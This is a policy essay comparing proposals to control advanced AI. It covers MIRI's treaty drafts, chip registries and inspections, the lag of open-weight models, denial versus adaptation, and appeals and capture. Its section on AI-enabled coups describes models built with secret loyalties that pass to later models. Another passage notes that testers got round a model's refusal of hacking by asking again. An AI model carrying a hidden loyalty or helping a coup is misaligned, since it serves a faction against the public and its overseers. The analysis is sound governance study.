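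On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could become a first version of the agency's inspections if the G20 agreed on who would carry them out. But the G20 works by consensus, and in September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

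## A proposed treaty to prevent superintelligence through one monitoring body

Belfield's plan would let certified countries train ever larger models under inspection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants governments to stop such training. It expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. Under its proposed treaty, one international body would decide which training runs may go ahead, who may receive AI chips and which AI research is legal. As a last resort, members could bomb a data centre used to break the rules.

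The treaty exists in two versions. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised it as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The revision keeps much of the wording but changes who would be in charge.

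| | The book's treaty | The November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Central body | An International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors | A Coalition Technical Body that coordinates, while the United States and China also verify for themselves |
| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China, which may add others |
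| How the Council decides | Mostly by majority, with no vetoes | Unanimously |
| Medium-sized training runs | The agency's silence for 30 days normally counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Restricted research | Any improvement to frontier methods, and any approach to AI other than machine learning | Work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
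| Amendments | No member may object | The Council alone decides |

The agreement is the more realistic of the two proposals because neither the United States nor China is likely to join a body that can outvote it. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in the Authority that Baruch proposed. But the agreement's unanimity rule also lets each country block action against itself. Under either proposal, a single central body would approve both training runs and chip transfers.

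### What each article would do

| Articles | Main content | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| I–III | Ban superintelligence, define terms, create the central body | Nonproliferation |
| IV | Ban large training runs and require approval for medium ones | Nonproliferation for the ban, access control for the approvals |
| V | Bring chip clusters into declared sites | Nonproliferation |
| VI | Monitor chip factories and require permission for transfers | Nonproliferation for the factories, export control for the transfers |
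| VII | Monitor and limit what the chips do | Access control |
| VIII–IX | Restrict research and watch researchers | Nonproliferation; the limits on sharing work like export control, but apply at home too |
| X–XI | Pool intelligence, inspect suspected sites, settle disputes | Nonproliferation |
| XII | Permit sanctions, sabotage and military force | Nonproliferation |
| XIII | Test new models to see whether the limits need changing | Nonproliferation |
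| XIV–XV | Set terms for revising and leaving the pact | Nonproliferation |

The access controls apply to chips and training, so nobody would need permission to use an existing model. Scher and colleagues mention barring non-members from hosted models only as an optional measure.

#### Training

Both drafts ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval. To get it, the developer must disclose its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. Under the agreement, the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. A developer may not spend more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations on further training of a model that predates the pact. The central body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

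The proposed treaty would treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. Baruch's consultants took the same approach to unauthorised uranium mining.

The ban would cover models now considered ordinary. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They prefer to stop too early because, once a model that is dangerous to run exists, governments would have to police everyday use as well as training. They add that many experts put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 10 percent, and that no other industry is allowed to take such a risk.

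If the 10 percent estimate is roughly right, it justifies very large sacrifices. But the case for this treaty also depends on how much of the risk it would remove and how much risk of war it would add.

#### Chips

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, register it and bring it into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to university laboratories but hardly any hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until the central body certified its destruction.

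At the declared sites, inspectors would monitor the chips with cameras and power readings, and could rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

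Suppose Malaysia had joined the treaty and the company in Kuala Lumpur bought its 1,000 chips. The company could run existing models on them all day. But 1,000 chips can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in under three hours, so it would need an American and a Chinese inspector in the building for almost any serious training.

Members could normally sell chips to one another after giving 14 days' notice. The Council would have to approve each sale of chipmaking machines unanimously, because a country could build factories as a member and then leave. China could therefore stop ASML from supplying a factory in Japan. CoCom's members had a similar veto, but they used it to block sales to communist countries. The Council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips.

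Non-members would normally get neither AI chips nor the machines to make them, and members would need permission to sell non-members even the kind of processor used in phones. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the NPT.

#### Research

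The central body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that nobody may do. Restricted subjects would include more efficient training methods, ways of training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work would also be banned. Each government would set penalties, and foreign officials could interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some companies. The book's treaty would also let them track researchers' whereabouts.

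Scher and colleagues think restricting AI research is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private company. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works. Given the encryption cases, a law against publishing training methods would probably be challenged too.

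### How many chips an evader would need

Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the limits, and set a target date for finding each. They assume about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per chip per second, two and a half times the rate used above for Belfield's threshold.

| H100 chips | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Target for finding the cluster | What would help foreign inspectors find it |
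|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, informants; satellites a little |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, informants |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records and informants; inspections a little |

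For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each target in the schedule falls just before the cluster could finish a banned training run. But the schedule contradicts the agreement's text, which gives governments 120 days to register even the smallest covered clusters.

The low limit makes evasion much harder to detect. Inspectors under Belfield's proposal would be looking for about 29,000 chips running for 100 days and drawing 20 megawatts. Under this treaty, an evader with 100 days would need only about 117 chips, drawing some 80 kilowatts, which neither a satellite nor a power company would notice. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 1,000 of them, one percent of the lower figure, would finish a banned run in 12 days.

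An evader could also spread 1,000 chips over 63 sites, none with more than 16. Linking them for one training run would be illegal, but each site would look legal on its own. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind experiment that trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and little loss of quality. If that works at scale, it weakens both the rule on clusters and the plan to use slow cables to prevent training.

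One missed run of this size would probably not be a disaster. The limit is deliberately below the level that Scher and colleagues consider dangerous with 2025 training methods, and the same 100 hidden chips would need 32 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This margin depends on training methods staying the same.

### Why the pact restricts research

Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If this continues:

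time needed after *y* years = time needed now ÷ 3<sup>*y*</sup>

After five years the computation needed is divided by 243, so the 100 hidden chips could match a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 48 days instead of 32 years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved roughly two years' worth of computation by itself.

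The strongest argument for the research ban is that without one, any limit on computing power becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues call the ban regrettable but necessary, and say it can stay narrow. The November text is narrower than the book's version, which would restrict even small improvements to frontier methods. But the November text is still vague, because the officials who enforce the ban would also decide what it covers.

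The ban is also the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to verify. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice a large secret project, but admit that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new kind of AI without being detected. Outlawing the work would still slow it, because most researchers want to work legally and publish papers. It is much less clear how much a ban would slow a government's secret laboratory.

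Another objection is that a halt would delay the safety research it is meant to make time for. Stronger models could help work out how to make superintelligence safe, so a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that models too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to help, and that any strong enough to help may not be trustworthy. This is a fair reason to doubt that a short pause would be enough, but it doesn't show that decades of work with older models would succeed.

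The agreement would let people keep using existing models because those of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. The models of December 2026 are far more capable, so a pact signed now might have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive.

### The Pause Button: controlling computing power alone

The Pause Button proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues takes most of its mechanisms from an earlier MIRI report and shares many with MIRI's proposed treaty. It includes a global chip registry, export controls and identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power. It would also set production quotas for chipmakers, like those the US government sets for makers of controlled drugs. But it has no research ban, no clause on military force and no computing limit of its own. The limit it quotes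 from other regulatory proposals, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, is ten times MIRI's.

It relies more on the chips to enforce the rules. Under offline licensing, each licence allows a chip a set number of operations, after which the chip slows down or stops. The authority would pause AI development by no longer renewing licences. A version using updated chip software might be ready within a year, though a skilled owner could tamper with it. A sealed box containing a second processor to supervise the chip would be safer but needs several years of research. MIRI's agreement relies on inspectors at first because such devices are not ready.

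A budget for each chip does not by itself limit how many chips someone combines. If each of 10,000 chips had a licence for 10<sup>21</sup> operations, together they could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 12 days, before any licence needed renewal. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this kind of evasion and want the chips to keep secure records that auditors can add up.

They also propose model locking, in which the chips encrypt a model's weights during training and an outside body holds the key. This form of access control would make a stolen copy of the weights useless, but it would not stop the developer from misusing the model inside the secure site.

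Because the proposal does not restrict research, governments would accept it more easily, but it would not last as long. At the historical rate of progress, an authority that started with a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> would have to cut it to about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> within five years to keep the same models out of reach. The expert panel responsible for revising the ceiling would be taking away permission from more companies every year.

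### Inspecting and attacking a state that refuses

Under both MIRI drafts, any member may ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile search vehicles that leave it. The chemical weapons council can only vote to stop such an inspection, whereas MIRI's Council has to approve it, by a majority in the book's treaty and unanimously in the agreement. Under the agreement, China or the United States could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. The accused state also has a say in who the inspectors are.

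The agreement partly makes up for this with espionage. Both governments must run their own verification programmes, and the technical body must give them everything it learns. Members may not obstruct one another's satellites, and they must offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures could reveal a violation, but they would not get inspectors into a facility.

If the Council confirms a violation, it can order a state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and air strikes. A member may also act without waiting for the Council if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the pact, is trying to build superintelligence. It must try milder measures first except in an emergency, explain the attack publicly and stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews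 the attack afterwards. That review also needs unanimity, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

The obvious objection is that this could start a war. Scher and colleagues answer that governments would attack anyway if they thought their survival was at stake, and that clear rules make the threat more credible and its misuse less likely. Abecassis, who co-wrote the agreement, describes it as a defensive military coalition and compares it to past alliances between former rivals facing an urgent common threat. Those allies could usually see who the enemy was, but under this agreement the enemy might be another member, and each member would judge the evidence for itself.

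The threat to strike data centres is credible mainly against weaker countries. No government is likely to bomb a data centre in China, Russia or the United States and trust a treaty to prevent retaliation. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it. Strikes can also disrupt monitoring. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors and lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. A strike on a data centre would destroy the chips but not copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere.

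### Countries that stay out or leave

A country outside the treaty could keep improving its AI after members stopped. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years. Their treaty would encourage other countries to join by letting only members buy and use chips, under supervision. This is a good incentive as long as so few countries can make advanced chips. It does less to address chips that outsiders already own or research that needs few chips.

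A member could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months for the NPT. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines, and it could still be attacked after leaving. The treaty's text closes the gap that North Korea used in the NPT, but a government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues suggest that China and the United States could also install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

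### Support from governments

Scher and colleagues cite no government that backs their draft. They write that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development, and concede that the agreement would give up the American lead. They can point only to support from individuals. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The statement does not commit its signatories to a 16-chip limit or to air strikes.

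The American government rejects centralised control and constraining global rules, which comes close to outright opposition to such a treaty. Xi Jinping called at Shenzhen for coordination on safety, but that is far less than letting American inspectors approve Chinese training runs.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will is often missing until an alarming event suddenly creates it. It suggests that governments might adopt the agreement in stages. They might begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second step. The two countries would not test ways of verifying limits on training until the third.

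## Could one authority hold the technology, and should it?

An authority that owned the best models and the largest chip clusters could decide who used the most advanced AI for as long as it stayed ahead. But it could not keep an ability such as expert hacking from others for long, because developers outside its reach publish models nearly as good within months. Owning the most advanced AI would also give whoever ran the authority, or seized it, an advantage over everyone else. A single licensing office poses much less of this danger because it does not hold the models it rules on.

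### The lag between closed and open models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can refuse access to them. Refusing someone a closed model therefore helps only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally good one. Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding, for each day's best open-weight model, the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better across many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a later estimate for hacking alone. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, compares individual models, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), does the same for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and separates public tests, which developers can practise on, from private ones.

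| Source | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

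The private tests are probably the better guide, because an attacker needs a model that can handle problems its developer did not prepare it for. Epoch AI also warns that its figure may be too low, since developers of closed models do not release all their best ones. All the estimates put open models less than a year behind closed ones, but it is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's results show open models catching up from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months to four.

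CAISI still rates GLM-5.2 as significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, but an attacker may not need the strongest. AISI had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier, and a full attempt cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed model. Safeguards did little to stop the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task.

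### Cheaper training and stolen weights

Controls that rely on counting chips weaken as training a model of a given capability takes less computation. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores level with Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, while Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 86 times as many. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, and distillation may have helped Kimi K2.5, so better algorithms probably do not explain the whole difference. GPT-5, which scores slightly higher, took about 11 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5, though its figure is also uncertain.

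A rule covering only models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have applied to Grok 4 but not to Kimi K2.5, which equaled it half a year later. At the working speed assumed for Belfield's threshold, training Grok 4 on the 1,000 chips that the company in Kuala Lumpur wanted would take about 40 years, while training Kimi K2.5 would take five and a half months if the company had engineers who knew how.

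For a small group, though, falling costs matter less than publication. Suppose better algorithms cut the cost of training a given model to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. Then:

years until a group can afford it = log(cost today ÷ the group's budget) ÷ log 3

A group with $100,000 would have to wait more than six years to afford a model that costs $100 million today, or somewhat less if chips also get cheaper. If it can download an equivalent model, it waits only months. The wait is therefore short largely because a few well-funded companies, the leading ones Chinese, choose to publish their models. If they all stopped, a central authority might keep a dangerous ability from criminals for years, though not from large states. No Western authority could make them all stop, and China's draft controls would automatically license new open releases.

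Model weights could also escape the authority's control through theft. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about four and a half hours. Hosts can slow this down by limiting how much data leaves their servers. Giving weights to vetted outsiders is riskier. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. The temptation to steal grows as the authority gets further ahead, because a thief gains little if an open model will be as good in a few months.

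### What export controls can still reach

A government keeps some influence even after a model's weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they act at the right chokepoints. Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* identifies the main chokepoints as the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise a model. Controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles.

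Suppose the company in Kuala Lumpur has downloaded GLM-5.2 and wants to offer it to millions of customers. The US government can't undo the download, but it can deny the company the chips needed to serve so many people. If the company hires an American firm to adapt the model, the government could also require a licence for that work. It already requires one for helping some dangerous customers, such as military-intelligence agencies in China and Russia, even if the helper supplies nothing on the control list.

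These chokepoints suit a policy aimed at armies and large companies. They do little to stop a criminal gang, because a hacking attempt that costs $46 needs little rented computing power. A gang could also adapt the model on its own or hire someone outside the United States to do it. Khawam expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever Washington does, and wants officials to work out what their tools can do before they have to improvise in the next perceived crisis.

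A Just Security article argues that controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power but leads by only about six months.

### Deny or adapt

In a 2025 strategy paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made an unusually clear case for indefinitely denying terrorists and other malicious groups access to models that could be misused catastrophically. They would track advanced chips, secure the weights of these models, and build safeguards into them. They deal with rivalry between great powers separately. Their case for denial is strong if one attack could kill millions of people, because even a very rare failure of defence would then be unacceptable.

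In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts most of those fears but thinks that indefinite denial would fail and would damage freedom. She argues that a government can watch the frontier, because it always takes huge clusters, but would struggle to control a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, because it gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and eventually suspect anyone with a large garden, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

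Toner would instead treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use it to help power and water companies rebuild their security, apply the best closed models to defensive software, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restriction becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was partly enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

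The two sides are closer than they sound. Toner supports delaying open releases for long enough to prepare, and thinks chip controls are realistic when they aim at frontier clusters. Toner also concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and that the argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control. A simple sum shows what they disagree about:

months of exposure = months defenders need − months until attackers get the ability

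If hospitals need a year to replace vulnerable systems and an open model that can exploit them arrives in five months, the hospitals are exposed for seven months. Denial is meant to delay the model's arrival, and adaptation is meant to speed up the replacement. If no defence exists, denial is the only option.

Evidence could therefore favour either side. The case for denial would be stronger if open developers failed for years to match a sudden jump in ability. The first good test is Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says the lag it has measured for open models does not predict whether they will match that jump. The case for adaptation would be stronger if serious attacks did not increase after an open model reached a level that experts had feared, or if defenders regularly finished their repairs first.

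Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Adaptation can solve this problem, because the browser's maker can get fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

On hacking, the 2026 figures support Toner, because the lag is short and no single government can lengthen it much. Biology is a harder case because vaccines and stockpiles can take years, so each month of delay is worth more, and a failure could be far worse. But companies that make DNA are a better place to stop an attacker than an AI model is when anyone can download a rival model.

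### Bostrom's argument for global control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would follow if no adequate defence existed. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have avoided drawing one more through luck than care. In one of the paper's thought experiments, physicists discover in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Banning glass or batteries would be hopeless, and a few people in any large population would use the weapon.

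Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, as Bostrom describes it, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would do great harm even at a cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

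Better policing would deal with the homemade bomb if every country did it. Bostrom describes one version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. A weapon that rewarded whichever state struck first would require strong global governance.

Bostrom concedes that such powers could serve a tyrant. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, its rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He therefore presents the hypothesis as one reason for stronger control, to weigh against other considerations, and does not conclude that governments should build the surveillance system now.

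Bostrom's argument supports a single AI authority only if AI is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The evidence so far does not show that it is. Software makers can fix the flaws that a hacking model finds, and making a pathogen still requires a laboratory. If AI did make mass killing as easy as in Bostrom's example, an authority that controlled only the most advanced models would not help, because it would have to monitor homes once the dangerous capability could run on a home computer.

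### One project instead of several

Two studies from Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examine a smaller step that Western governments could take. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) considers merging the leading American and allied AGI projects. It tentatively concludes that this would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, and finds the effects on racing and security unclear.

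A merger would end the race between American companies, so they would not have to cut corners to beat each other. It might also pool enough computing power to lengthen the lead over China, which would leave time to pause for safety work. But China might see the merger as a bid for dominance and speed up its own programme or merge its own companies. Hendrycks and co-authors expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems to be heading for dominance, and a single Western project would be an obvious target. The lead might not grow much either, since a sixteenfold advantage in computing power has produced only a small one.

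For security, the choice is between one safe and several. If *n* companies each have a chance *p* of losing their weights to a thief in a year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If five companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of having their model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 23 percent. A single project is safer if its own risk is lower than that. It could afford better guards, but every spy service would concentrate on it, and it might need as many buildings and staff as the five companies combined. A theft would also do more damage if the project's model were further ahead of everyone else's.

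Several companies also make different mistakes. If one trains a model with a hidden fault, rivals may notice and customers can switch, whereas a fault in a model that everyone depends on affects everyone at once. A single project could keep several teams that check one another, but they would all work for the same director.

### Seizing control from inside

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why the director matters. Leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle.

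The study names three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would pass it on to the models it helped to make. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. If one institution owned all the frontier models, exclusive access would be almost certain, and nobody outside would have an equally good model to search for secret loyalties. A licensing authority could still favour its friends, but it would have to persuade or take over a company before it could use a model itself.

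A partial remedy is for the authority to encrypt the weights and split the key among five holders, at least three of whom must cooperate to unlock them. If each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is under 1 percent. Requiring all five would make misuse even less likely, but any one of them could then block a legitimate use, as with the veto in MIRI's agreement.

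The internet already uses this method to protect the master key that authenticates its address system. The key is kept at two secure sites, each with seven assigned volunteers, and since 2010 at least three of a site's seven have had to take part before the key can be used there. The volunteers come from different countries. The Clipper chip also split its keys, but between two agencies of the same government. If all five holders lived under one government's laws, that government could pressure them all, so their risks would not be independent.

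Splitting the keys also doesn't protect against a model with a secret loyalty, because the keyholders would unlock it without knowing about the loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore also recommends outside audits of models, firm rules against AI helping in a coup, and access for more than one part of government. A legislature and courts with their own access to the best models would have a better chance of noticing how the executive was using them.

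### Mistakes, appeals and expiry dates

The June 2026 order on Anthropic shows how easily one office can skip its own checks. BIS normally consults other departments on licence applications, but S&P Global (2026) reports that the order did not go through an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that it did not need one. A combined authority would have more chances to skip reviews, because its decisions would cover chips, weights and users.

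Anyone the authority refused would need a way to appeal to people who did not make the decision. The UN has tried this for people it blacklists for links to al-Qaeda, who lose access to their money and cannot travel. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down EU measures that enforced the blacklist, because the people on it had no fair hearing. The UN Security Council set up an ombudsperson's office in December 2009. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it, or the committee sends the case to the Security Council.

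This is a good model because the burden falls on the governments that want the restriction. But it is slow, because the ombudsperson first spends months gathering information. If a company won its AI appeal after nine months, open models would probably have matched the one it gained access to. The authority could allow limited use during an appeal unless it could show a grave danger.

American courts have required quicker decisions where a licence affects speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor must promptly either license a film or go to court, where the censor must prove that the film is unprotected. Whether model weights are speech is unsettled, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building constitutional protections into any licensing of them regardless. That seems sensible, because a court could later strike down a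 system that lacked them.

Controls also tend to remain in force after the reasons for them have gone, as happened at CoCom, where one member could keep an item on the list. A sunset clause makes a rule lapse unless officials renew it. BIS, for example, has a temporary category for new technology, and entries in it expire after a year unless renewed. In January 2020 it used the category for software that helps train AI to analyse satellite images, and it renewed the entry a year later.

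Sunset clauses can fail if a government can use another power to keep the same controls. Congress let the main American export control law expire in 2001, but presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force until Congress passed a new law in 2018. An AI authority's founding treaty would have to rule out such substitutes. It should probably also require more votes to renew a control than to drop it, since officials seldom want to give up a power.

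### Capture by the leading companies

An authority would depend on the leading developers for much of its expertise, and those developers would gain from rules that their competitors could not meet. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, including open ones. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a British law firm, finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and that sophisticated attackers would get the capabilities anyway.

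Opponents of restricting open-weight models have interests too. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others praised these models for keeping the gains of AI widely shared, but Nvidia also sells chips to the people who run them. A letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies is better evidence of what smaller firms could lose from restrictions. Nearly half of the founders who answered its survey used open-weight models in their products.

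Published criteria would make favouritism harder. A Lawfare article argues that an arbitrary process with unknown standards is unlikely to make anyone safer, and suggests that passing it might depend as much on good relations with the government as on safety. It adds that pre-release reviews can miss dangers from models that companies use only internally. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model, and proposes tiers of openness based on assessed risk.

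BIS has published exact criteria for chips since 2022, and Nvidia designed around them within months. This is a drawback of publishing criteria, but secrecy would only delay it, because companies would infer the threshold from refusals. Publication also lets outsiders see whom a rule affects and argue for changes. It is less useful if the leading companies write the criteria, so the authority would need its own testers who could tell when a requirement served a company better than the public.

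### Those left outside

Most countries have no frontier developer and few advanced chips. They could join an authority but have little say over what it released. Developing states have long made roughly the same complaint about the suppliers' groups. Even close partners have trouble planning around American policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls that policy inconsistent and says each change affects industrial plans in places such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

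Excluded countries can turn to China. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a large service for accessing AI models, in late 2024. By 2026 they accounted for about 61 percent of use among its top models. Lawfare suggests that trying to keep a lead by denying others access may have sped up the loss of that lead. Low prices probably explain much of the rise, so this is weak evidence about the controls. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, warns that the free models also create dependence, since Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the services around them.

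Excluding people by nationality would also hurt the country that did it. Mint, an Indian newspaper, pointed out after the June order that the United States had built its lead partly on global talent.

The proposed remedy is to guarantee members access on fixed terms. The IAEA fuel bank is a small working example. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a trade that would also reach non-members. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent evaluation. According to the paper, this would reduce dependence on China without giving away the most advanced models, but the range of models both safe enough to publish and good enough to compete is narrow.

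Guarantees are hardest to keep when everyone wants the same thing at once. In 2021 COVAX, an international scheme to share Covid vaccines, delivered less than half of the two billion doses it had planned. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, facing its own outbreak, held back exports from COVAX's main manufacturer. A country that had been promised a share of an AI authority's computing power could lose it in the same way during a cyberattack. The guarantee would be more reliable if some of the machines were in other member countries.

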